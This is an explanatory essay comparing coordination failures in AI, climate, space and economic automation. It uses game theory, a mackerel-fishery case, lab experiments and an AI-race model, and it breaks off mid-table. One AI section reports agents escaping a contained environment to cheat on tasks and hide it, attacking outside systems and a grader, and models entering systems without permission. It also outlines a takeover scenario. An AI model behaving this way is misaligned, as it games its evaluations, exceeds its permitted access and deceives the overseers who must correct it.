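# Coordination Failure and Existential Risk: Comparing AI, Climate, Space and the Economic Transition

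## What coordination failure is and how it could end in catastrophe

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for every party than one they could have reached by acting together. Nobody involved has to be foolish or malicious. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain overfishing, arms races and bank runs. Some philosophers and economists now argue that states and companies, each acting sensibly, could cause a disaster from which humanity would never recover. Versions of this argument exist for advanced AI, climate change, activity in space and the shift to an economy in which machines do most of the work.

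The mackerel fishery of the north-east Atlantic is a small, well-documented case of coordination failure. Six parties fish the stock: Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Norway, the United Kingdom, Greenland and the European Union (Jonassen 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). A scientific body, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), recommends a total catch each year, but the six have struggled to agree on how to divide it and have set quotas unilaterally. Together, those quotas led to catches that averaged 39% above the advice over 15 years, according to the Marine Stewardship Council's *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut*. No government had much reason to cut its quota alone, because it would have lost income immediately and left most of the spared fish to its neighbours' boats.

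By autumn 2025 the stock had fallen below its critical threshold. ICES advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes for 2026. Scientists had expected the fleets to take 755,143 tonnes in 2025, according to the Blue Marine Foundation's *Mackerel fishing should be cut by 70% to prevent stock collapse*. The fisheries had lost their sustainability certificate years before, and some retailers were switching to other fish. The delegations noted the advice but still agreed on 299,010 tonnes, more than 70% above it, according to an agreed record published by the Scottish Government.

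The mackerel stock did not collapse, and in September 2026 ICES doubled its recommended catch for 2027 to just under 352,000 tonnes because the spawning stock was back above the precautionary limit. The mackerel are still overfished, and even the doubled figure means an 11% cut in catches, as Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Maquereau : les scientifiques recommandent une baisse des captures de 11% dans l'Atlantique* (2026) reported. But time and restraint can repair the damage done so far.

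### Existential and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived. Existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe, though writers also use the term for a specific threat that could cause one. A global catastrophe is very large worldwide harm from which humanity could recover. Authors disagree about how large the harm must be, and some set the minimum at billions of deaths, so two estimates of "global catastrophe" may refer to different events.

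Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, set out the difference between disaster and extinction in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). He used a standard formula for the value of the future:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here c is consumption, u is the wellbeing people get from it, ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, S is a survival term that equals 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards, and E denotes expected value. In an ordinary disaster c falls and later recovers, but extinction sets S to 0 permanently, so every later term in the sum is zero.

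How much worse extinction is than a catastrophe with survivors depends partly on ethics. At a discount rate of 5% a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives five hundred years from now, a conclusion that Leigh expects most people to reject. People also disagree about how to count those who do not yet exist. On the total view, extinction destroys the value of all the good lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, it harms only those alive at the time, so killing everyone is only slightly worse than killing nearly everyone. Leigh points out that the case for spending money on prevention holds on either view. He cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones in which spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight.

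A comparison of risks has to separate events that kill many people from events that kill everyone. A table that puts the chance that climate change kills a billion people in the same column as the chance that AI kills everyone will mislead. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the literature, concluded that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental degradation are likely enough and bad enough to justify strong preventive efforts, but that it is unclear how plausible they are as causes of extinction.

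### The prisoner's dilemma and the public good

Suppose two states, A and B, share a fish stock, and each chooses between restraint and overfishing. The table gives A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A overfishes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from overfishing. If B overfishes, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from overfishing. Overfishing is therefore worth one point more to A whatever B does, so game theorists say that overfishing dominates restraint. B faces the same payoffs, so both overfish and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both restrained. This result is a Nash equilibrium because neither state can gain by changing its own choice alone. It is the only one in the table, since in every other cell at least one state would do better by switching to overfishing.

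This is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) credits the psychologist Robyn Dawes with the definition for any number of parties, which has two conditions. Each party does better by defecting, whatever the others do, and everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Some coordination failures do not meet the first condition. In the stag hunt, for example, a party prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the others to cooperate.

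A promise does not change the numbers in the table, but a fine of more than 1 point for overfishing makes restraint the better choice in both columns, provided that someone can detect overfishing and collect the fine. Repetition can also help if the states fish every year and each threatens to overfish for ever after a single breach. A cheat then gains 1 point this year and loses 2 in every later year, so restraint is the better choice for any state that values next year at least a third as much as this one. The threat fails if the breach itself causes extinction, because nobody is left to carry it out.

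In this game, one state's restraint also benefits the other. A public good is the extreme case, a benefit from which nobody can be excluded and which one person's use does not diminish. Human survival is a public good, but a mackerel is not, because the boat that catches it leaves one fewer for the rest. People can enjoy a public good without contributing to it, which is called free-riding, and if enough of them do so there will be too little of it. Leigh's Australian Treasury address applies this to governments. Each has reason to hope that others will pay for safer laboratories or for controls on frontier AI (the most capable general models of the time), since the whole world benefits but the money comes from one national budget. Future generations have the most to gain, but they cannot vote or pay.

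### From Olson to Moloch

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the classic treatment of the free-rider problem. Members of a large group may all want the same thing and still fail to act, because each will enjoy the result whether or not they helped. Three years later the ecologist Garrett Hardin described herders who each add animals to a shared pasture until they ruin it, and called this the tragedy of the commons.

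Thomas Schelling, also an economist, studied what happens when many parties face the same either-or choice. Dasdan takes from this work the point that the temptation to defect can grow with the size of the group, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose each defector gains b and causes total harm h, spread evenly over N parties. A defector bears only h/N of the harm it causes, so it gains by defecting whenever b is greater than h/N. If everyone defects, each party bears a total harm of h, so all of them lose if h is greater than b. Suppose b = 1 and h = 3. With two parties, each would bear 1.5 of the harm from its own defection, so neither defects. With six, the number of claimants to the mackerel, each would bear only 0.5, so each gains a net 0.5 by defecting, but when all six defect, each has a net loss of 2.

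Coordination failure is not inevitable. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in 1990 that communities can manage a commons well when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, members can monitor one another and penalties rise with repeated offences. States and AI companies meet few of those conditions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to human survival. He argued in 2002 that reductions in existential risk are global public goods, so markets may supply too little of them. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave the idea its best-known popular form in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". Alexander used Moloch, the name of a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, to describe competition in which one party sacrifices something it values to get ahead and the others do the same. They all end up in the same relative position, with less than they had.

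Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume people are 100% selfish, and argues that 95% would be enough to change the picture. In the table above, a state that gives its neighbour's payoff a weight of 5% and its own 95% would still overfish. Overfishing gains a state 1 point and costs its neighbour 3, so restraint wins only if a state cares at least a third as much about its neighbour as about itself. A 5% weight is enough once the harm to others is more than nineteen times the gain. The harm from an existential catastrophe would easily exceed that for a party convinced that its own choice would cause one. However, most parties add only a little to the probability, and many doubt that the danger exists.

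### Three roles in a catastrophe

Coordination failure can contribute to a catastrophe in different ways, and the difference affects how much good cooperation could do.

Coordination failure can create the danger of catastrophe. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) uses the term "commons risk" for cases in which many people knowingly continue a harmful activity because each bears little of the harm. It puts war in a related class, "conflict risk", because the parties harm one another on purpose even though some settlement would have left them all better off. Full cooperation would prevent such risks from arising.

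Coordination failure can also make dangers it does not cause more likely. For example, if every state relies on the others to search for asteroids, one that could have been deflected may arrive undetected. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat bad global governance as a risk factor, a condition that makes catastrophe more likely but is not itself the catastrophe. In one of their examples, an AI agent learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They class the origin of this catastrophe as "unseen", meaning that a small group sets it off without knowing the danger. A race between developers could make such an accident more likely, but ending the race would not solve the technical problem of making the agent safe.

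Finally, coordination failure can block the response once harm has begun. Cooperation gets harder when communication breaks down, parties cannot observe defection, or trust falls, and a fast-moving disaster can cause all three. Parties can also fail to cooperate despite clear warning, as the mackerel states did in 2025 when they had precise advice and still set a catch limit far above it. In that fishery, coordination failure both created the problem and obstructed the remedy, and it can do the same with the larger risks.

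### Three layers of defence

Most disasters come nowhere near causing extinction, because something stops them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues group the obstacles into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from growing to global scale. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or from ruling out long-term recovery; people live scattered across the planet, some of them isolated for months at a time or with years of stored food. A danger must get through all three, so its probability of causing extinction is

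p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction.

The last factor, e, can matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one danger has c = 0.5, g = 0.2 and e = 0.001, and a second has c = 0.05, g = 0.4 and e = 0.5. The first is five times more likely to become a global catastrophe (10% against 2%), but the second is a hundred times more likely to cause extinction (1% against 0.01%).

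The formula also shows why coordination failure matters even where it is not the original cause. If poor cooperation doubled each of the three factors, the chance of extinction would rise eightfold. Poor cooperation can weaken even the last layer. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, pandemics and several other shocks, found none that was resilient to all of them. Australia did well across the widest range, but it would still need continued trade and international cooperation.

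The layers imply that anyone proposing a path to catastrophe should be able to explain why people would fail to prevent it, why they could not contain it, and why the survivors would never recover. For many alarming scenarios, there is a good explanation of the failure to prevent them but none of the failure to recover. The framework from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues is limited because it leaves out interactions between the layers and covers only extinction. For a permanent loss that leaves people alive, the last question should be whether they could ever regain what they lost.

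### The four areas

Companies and states are competing to build more capable AI, and this competition may push them to take less care than they would all prefer. More capable AI brings its builder profit or strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of safety work goes to rivals and later generations. The feared outcomes include AI systems escaping human control and people using AI to do enormous harm.

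Climate change is closest to the textbook commons problem. Each country gets the full benefit of the fossil fuel it burns and shares the warming with the rest of the world. The coordination failure is plain, but it is harder to show how severe warming would lead to extinction or permanent collapse.

In space, each operator that adds satellites to a crowded orbit bears only part of the collision risk it creates. The worst result in orbit would be a debris cascade (Kessler syndrome), in which fragments from one collision cause further collisions. States could also fight with weapons in space or over claims beyond Earth. Settlements on other planets might make humanity more resilient, though the political scientist Daniel Deudney and others argue that expansion into space would increase other dangers.

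The economic transition is the shift to an economy in which AI and robots do most of the work people are now paid for. Competition could drive it faster, or on worse terms, than firms and governments would choose together. Dasdan models a milder version, in which firms turn every productivity gain into more output although they and their workers would all be better off if every firm held back. Of the four risks, the economic transition has the most disputed claim to be existential. Unemployment and inequality can do great harm and still be reversible. The transition would become existential only if governments and companies that no longer depended on human labour stopped responding to human interests, and people could never regain their influence. The nearest category in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues is "capability risk", the permanent loss of an ability that a society needs to survive in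 the long run, such as the ability to adapt. The same AI systems would cause both this danger and the AI risks above, so a comparison that lists the loss of human control under both headings will count it twice.

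## Working out which kind of coordination problem each case is

A fine for overfishing can solve a prisoner's dilemma because it changes what each state wants to do. In some other coordination failures, the parties already want to hold back and only need confidence that the others will too, so inspectors would help more than fines. Anyone who proposes a remedy for one of the four risks is therefore making a claim about which kind of coordination problem it is.

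### Stag hunt and chicken

In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Hunting the stag corresponds to restraint.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 from restraint and 3 from defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 from restraint and 2 from defecting. Joint restraint and joint defection are both Nash equilibria, and both parties prefer joint restraint. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. A's expected payoff is 4q from restraint and 3q + 2(1 − q) from defecting, so A restrains only if q is above two-thirds. Two states that both want joint restraint will therefore both defect if each is only 60% sure that the other will restrain. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argued in Fortune (2026) that competition over AI between the US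 and China looks more like a stag hunt than a race, partly because mistrust could lead either side to overestimate the threat and escalate.

In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A holds firm | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

In chicken, each party does best by doing the opposite of the other. The game has two equilibria in which only one party yields, and each party wants the other to be the one that does. In a third equilibrium, neither can predict the other and each holds firm a third of the time, so they crash in one encounter out of nine. Two satellite operators play chicken if their spacecraft are about to collide and each would rather the other used the fuel to move. Reassurance backfires because a party that is sure the other will yield has no reason to yield itself.

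Two further games involve no coordination failure. In harmony, restraint is each party's best choice whatever the other does. In deadlock, both parties defect and prefer that outcome to joint restraint.

| Game | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to defection | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Defect | Penalties or rewards that change the payoffs |
| Stag hunt | Restrain | Defect | Verification and reassurance |
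| Chicken | Defect | Restrain | An agreed rule on who gives way |
| Harmony | Restrain | Restrain | Nothing is needed |
| Deadlock | Defect | Defect | Only a new offer that changes what the parties want |

A good treaty can change the game that countries are playing. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out. If a country loses more from the trade restrictions than it gains by free-riding, it wants to join as long as it expects the others to join. The treaty replaced a prisoner's dilemma with something close to a stag hunt.

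### When repeated play can sustain restraint

How patient states must be for the threat of permanent overfishing to deter a breach depends on three payoffs. Let T be the payoff from defecting against a restrained partner, R the payoff from joint restraint and P the payoff from joint defection. Let δ be the weight a state gives to next year relative to this one. A breach gains T − R once and then costs R − P in every later year, so restraint is the better choice when

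δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

In the fishing example this gives the one-third mentioned earlier.

The formula assumes that the partner notices a breach within a year. If cheating stays hidden for k years, δ^k must reach the same level. A state that could hide its cheating for five years will refrain from cheating only if its δ is at least 0.80, or 0.90 if it could hide it for ten. A threat that would deter cheating when breaches are noticed quickly can therefore fail when they are hidden.

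The threat of punishment also works only if the game is likely enough to continue. Suppose a state values next year at 95% of this one, but there is a 70% chance that the contest will be over by then. Its δ is 0.95 × 0.3, or about 0.29, which is too low for the threat to work. If both parties know which round is last, cooperation fails from the start. Nobody can punish a breach in the last round, so both defect in it. Since they will defect then anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Punishment is also harder in large groups, because a country that resumes polluting to punish one cheat harms everyone who kept the agreement.

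A race to build AI may end when one side succeeds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that invest over repeated rounds in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In each round, one of them may succeed, which ends the game. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is probably far off and if steady development brings greater benefits in the meantime than joint acceleration. When both countries expect AGI soon, those interim benefits matter little compared with the prize for being first and the danger of rushing.

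*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) contrasts the cases more sharply. It argues that overfishing and climate change start as prisoner's dilemmas and become stag hunts, because the damage accumulates visibly and reduces the reward for defecting. By contrast, it says, an AI lead compounds and rivals can hardly see it. This is too optimistic about fisheries, since the mackerel states kept overfishing after the damage was plain. The paper does allow that AI could become a stag hunt if leaders came to believe that a racer would probably lose control of the AI it built.

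### How separate efforts combine

How the parties' efforts combine also matters. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts from those that depend on the smallest or largest effort. In his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett applied similar categories to global problems and included mutual restraint, in which the benefit depends on everyone refraining from something.

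Asteroid deflection depends on the best single effort. One successful mission saves everyone, even if other countries' missions fail. A rich country may pay for the whole mission because its own survival is worth the price, though several rich countries could end up in a game of chicken, each waiting for another to pay.

Disease eradication is a weakest-link problem. Smallpox could have spread again from any country where it survived, so eradication depended on stopping the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977. This resembles a stag hunt, since eliminating the disease at home is worth much more to a country if the others eliminate it too. Rich countries also have a selfish reason to pay for the work in poor ones.

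Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a sum-of-efforts problem, because a tonne cut in any country counts the same. Each country gets only a small share of the benefit from its own cuts, so the usual result is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual-restraint problems include preventing the release of an engineered pathogen, where one violator may be enough to cause the disaster.

Adding parties can make the world safer or more dangerous, depending on the type of problem. If ten states each have an independent 50% chance of deflecting an asteroid, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. But if ten states each have an independent 95% chance of refraining from something that would kill everyone, the chance that all ten refrain is only about 60%. Frontier AI has elements of both. A method for making AI safe could be a best single effort if its inventor published it, but getting every developer to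 use it would be closer to a weakest link if one careless developer could cause a catastrophe.

### How beliefs change the game

Suppose two states can each race to build a powerful AI system or hold back. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0, but with probability p the winner faces ruin and also gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If both hold back, each gets 6.

| | B restrains | B races |
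|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 6, 6 | 0, 10(1 − p) |
| A races | 10(1 − p), 0 | 5(1 − p), 5(1 − p) |

Racing against a restrained rival has a payoff of 10(1 − p), which is more than 6 when p is below 0.4. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that point and a stag hunt above it. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races at any p below 1, so danger alone will not stop a race once it has begun. But as the danger rises, a state can be less sure that its rival will hold back and still choose restraint. It must be 71% sure at p = 0.5, 50% sure at p = 0.6, and only 9% sure at p = 0.9.

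States act on their own estimates of p, which may differ. Suppose A's estimate is 0.2 and B's is 0.5. A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but it knows that A will race, so it races too, even though both would prefer joint restraint. Evidence that persuades only the more worried state therefore does not stop the race.

Abraham and colleagues find a similar dividing line in a single-round version of their model. A country that accelerates against a steady rival raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B, and if either country accelerates, both bear an expected loss c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is smaller. They assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, which leaves out the disagreement in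 the example above.

The danger at which the game changes depends heavily on how bad ruin is. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that any arms control agreement over superintelligence would be extremely unstable, since each side would fear a breakout by the other. Another writer, Hunter Ash, argued in 2026 that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom were well above 50%. A philosophy teacher replied to both in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Set the value of a joint pause at zero, and let W be the gain from winning and D the loss from ruin. Racing against a paused rival stops paying when p exceeds

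W / (W + D)

This gives 50% only if ruin is as bad as winning is good. If ruin is nine times as bad, the figure is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the figure is 1%. In the table above, winning gains 4 over joint restraint and ruin loses 6, so the figure is 0.4.

The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, so the fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But that fear does make cooperation in a stag hunt harder. For example, assume that p = 0.2, ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, and each side has an even chance if both race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a state needs to be 44% sure that its rival won't race before it holds back itself. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure. The value of winning, W, is also uncertain. One reader commented that a leader might expect victory to bring a vastly longer life, which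 would make the prize enormous for that leader.

### Is restraint rational for both the US and China?

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Joint restraint does beat a joint race at every value of p in the table above, but each government can choose only its own restraint. That choice is rational if the government thinks the danger is above its threshold and is confident enough that the other side is also holding back.

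Their companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. If so, audits could give each party confidence that the others are constrained. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that a pact could work without trust if each side has good reason to believe the other is constrained. But audits cannot persuade the parties that racing is too dangerous. An article on AI verification in War on the Rocks concedes that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists.

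Some doubt that China has such an interest. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank (NIPP 2026), argues that China is behind in AI models and chips and would gain by slowing everyone else while it sped up. If that is right, China is in a prisoner's dilemma whatever the US believes, and both will race. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) claims more narrowly that China will not accept a pacing deal, a deliberate limit on how fast frontier AI improves, if the deal would keep it in second place permanently.

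A change to the table shows why a fixed second place matters. Suppose joint restraint freezes the two states where they are and gives the leader 8 points and the follower 4. The leader prefers restraint once p is above 0.2, but the follower, if it could win by racing alone, needs p to be above 0.6. At p = 0.5, only the leader wants the deal. If the leader gives 2 of its points to the follower, for instance by sharing the benefits of AI, both want the deal. Salib would instead have the US threaten to throttle China, to make refusing a deal worse for China.

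Which options a model includes can matter as much as the payoffs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the US and China in a single-round prisoner's dilemma where cooperation brings the most growth, but both countries sabotage each other.

The evidence about what the two governments believe is thin. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who run AI companies and have each put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and a speech in which Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control. At 10%, restraint is the better choice only if ruin is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, and Xi's remark doesn't show how likely he thinks losing control is. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a newsletter from KU Leuven's chair in ethics and AI, makes the more defensible claim that a moratorium can be in a state's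 own interest under certain conditions. Whether those conditions hold today is a separate question.

### Experiments on avoiding a shared disaster

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether people will pay to avert a disaster that would hit them all. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of the experiment, describes the design. Six players received €40 each and in each of ten rounds put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, they all lost their savings with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

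A player who paid the fair share of €20 was certain to keep the other €20 if the group reached its target. If nobody paid, a player could expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Reaching the target was therefore clearly worth the cost only at the highest risk, and even then only about half of the groups did so. Contributions rose with the risk, but most groups missed by a small margin, as *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* points out. Those groups paid nearly all the money needed and still risked losing what they had left.

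Barrett and Dannenberg added a stage in which players could make non-binding proposals and pledges. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and ran ten groups of ten in each of four versions of the game. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every player received €0.05 for each chip the group contributed. In the basic version, each player lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. In the other three, the players faced an uncertain loss of between €10 and €20, an uncertain threshold of between 100 and 200 chips, or both.

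| What players knew | Groups that avoided disaster | Average chips contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| Threshold only | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| Loss only | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

The payoffs explain the collapse. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth can spend €6 on 15 chips or lose €15, so contributing is better. Everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, which makes the game a stag hunt. If the threshold is unknown, each chip above the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. This is worth about €0.15 to the buyer, and the ordinary payment adds €0.05. A €1 chip therefore returns €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

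Pledges also became less reliable. When players knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least as much as they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold, 82% gave less than their pledge, and when the loss was uncertain as well, 75% did. Most groups in these two versions contributed fewer than 100 chips, so disaster was certain. Four groups reduced the risk to between 80% and 93%, but disaster happened anyway.

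In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation succeeds when the range of possible thresholds is narrow and fails when it is wide, with behaviour changing sharply around a dividing line. Better science could therefore help greatly or hardly at all, depending on whether it narrows the range past that line. An uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold, according to earlier research cited in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. The participants were students with equal stakes and a few euros to lose, so the experiments are weak evidence of how much governments will do. They are better evidence that whether people keep their word depends on the game, even when the players and their chance to talk stay the same.

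### Dasdan's five conditions

Dasdan proposes a single test for coordination failures that resist the usual remedies, which he calls structural tragedies. He lists five conditions:

1. Two or more parties decide independently.
2. Each chooses between restraint and defection, and defection harms the others.
3. Defection pays each party more, whatever the others do.
4. Every party prefers universal restraint to universal defection.
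5. Barriers such as secrecy or the lack of a central authority prevent enforcement.

He then offers a proof that, given the first two conditions, universal defection is the only equilibrium, is worse for everyone than universal restraint, and will persist if and only if the other three conditions also hold. Half of this is sound, since if defection is always best, everybody defects and no other outcome is stable.

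The "only if" half fails in the race between a state that puts the danger at 0.2 and one that puts it at 0.5. Defection is not always best for the more worried state, so condition 3 does not hold. But universal defection is still the only equilibrium, and both states prefer joint restraint. Someone who used the list as a filter would wrongly exclude this case.

Dasdan checks ten cases against the list, among them climate change, space debris, AI governance and firms' use of productivity gains, and finds that each meets all five conditions. But bank runs don't meet all five. Suppose a deposit earns 5% if it stays in the bank. A depositor who expects nobody else to withdraw does better to wait, and one who expects a run does better to withdraw first. This is a stag hunt, and Dasdan's own wording, that withdrawing pays "if others might withdraw", fits a stag hunt too. He credits deposit insurance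 with removing condition 3, but bank runs never met that condition. Insurance works by removing the fear that causes a run, so a guarantee that people believe in may never have to pay out, whereas a subsidy that solves a prisoner's dilemma has to be paid every time.

Condition 5 has a different problem. In a game played once, the payoffs already determine what each party will do, and enforcement is not one of the payoffs. If someone can fine defectors, the fine belongs in the payoffs, and condition 3 may no longer hold. If the parties meet again and can punish a breach, they are playing a repeated game, which needs its own analysis. Enforcement matters a great deal for whether anyone can change the game, but it doesn't identify which game they are playing. Dasdan also bases a severity index on the five conditions, so any mistake in applying them affects the index's scores.

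### The four areas

One check that works in all four areas is whether the parties would accept an enforceable rule that bound them all equally. Parties to a symmetric prisoner's dilemma would welcome such a rule. Parties that refuse it may be in a deadlock, or the people who bear the harm may not be among them.

| Area | Most plausible game | Signs of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Stag hunt for parties that fear ruin enough, though one party that does not can keep them all racing | A party that says it fears ruin keeps racing after inspectors confirm that its rivals have stopped, or a party stops alone |
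| Climate change | Prisoner's dilemma over a sum of efforts, with uncertain thresholds | Large emitters make deep cuts whatever others do, perhaps because clean power is cheaper, or countries keep their pledges once they can see that others are doing so |
| Space | Prisoner's dilemma over crowding and debris, and chicken when either of two satellites could move to avoid a collision | An operator pays to clear its own debris although rivals do not, as one that owns most of the satellites in an orbit might |
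| Economic transition | Prisoner's dilemma among firms over automation and among states over taxes | Firms or governments oppose a rule that would bind them all equally, which suggests a conflict between them and the people who lose from the transition |

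## AI: how competition could lower safety, and the attempt to slow down

An AI race could lead to catastrophe in four steps. Companies and states compete to build the most capable AI. Each does less safety work than it would like, because that work would slow it down. One of them builds a system that it cannot control. The system then does enormous damage or takes power for itself, and nobody can stop it or reverse the result.

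The first step is well established. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, says that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The second step is the one coordination could change, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect.

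The third step has already happened on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that act on their own) broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks and hid what they were doing, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. They hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) adds that they attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without permission, and Meta has disclosed a similar incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The developers did not permanently lose control in any of these cases.

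The fourth step is conjecture. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People would recover from that. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. For the three layers of defence, the incidents are evidence that prevention can fail, weak evidence about whether people could contain a much more capable system, and no evidence about whether survivors could recover.

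### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could lower safety. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

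Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader when

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

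The leader chooses the highest level of safety it can have without losing. This is Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, or 1 if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At half enmity, its safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. A less hostile follower gets some benefit from the leader's success, so it is less willing to risk disaster to win.

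The overall chance of disaster is an average over all possible leads. If both capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, small leads are more common than large ones, and the lead has the probability density 2(1 − Δ). At full enmity the chance of disaster is

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ = 2/3, or about 67%

At half enmity a lead of 0.5 or more makes the leader completely safe, so only smaller leads count:

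∫₀^0.5 (1 − 2Δ) × 2(1 − Δ) dΔ = 5/12, or about 42%

The paper's general formula gives the same two figures. Both depend on the range of capabilities, so neither is a forecast. If capability runs from 0 to 5, it matters much more than risk-taking, and the figure at full enmity drops from 67% to 19%.

### Information and the number of teams

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table applies their formulas to capabilities between 0 and 1.

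| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity | Five teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
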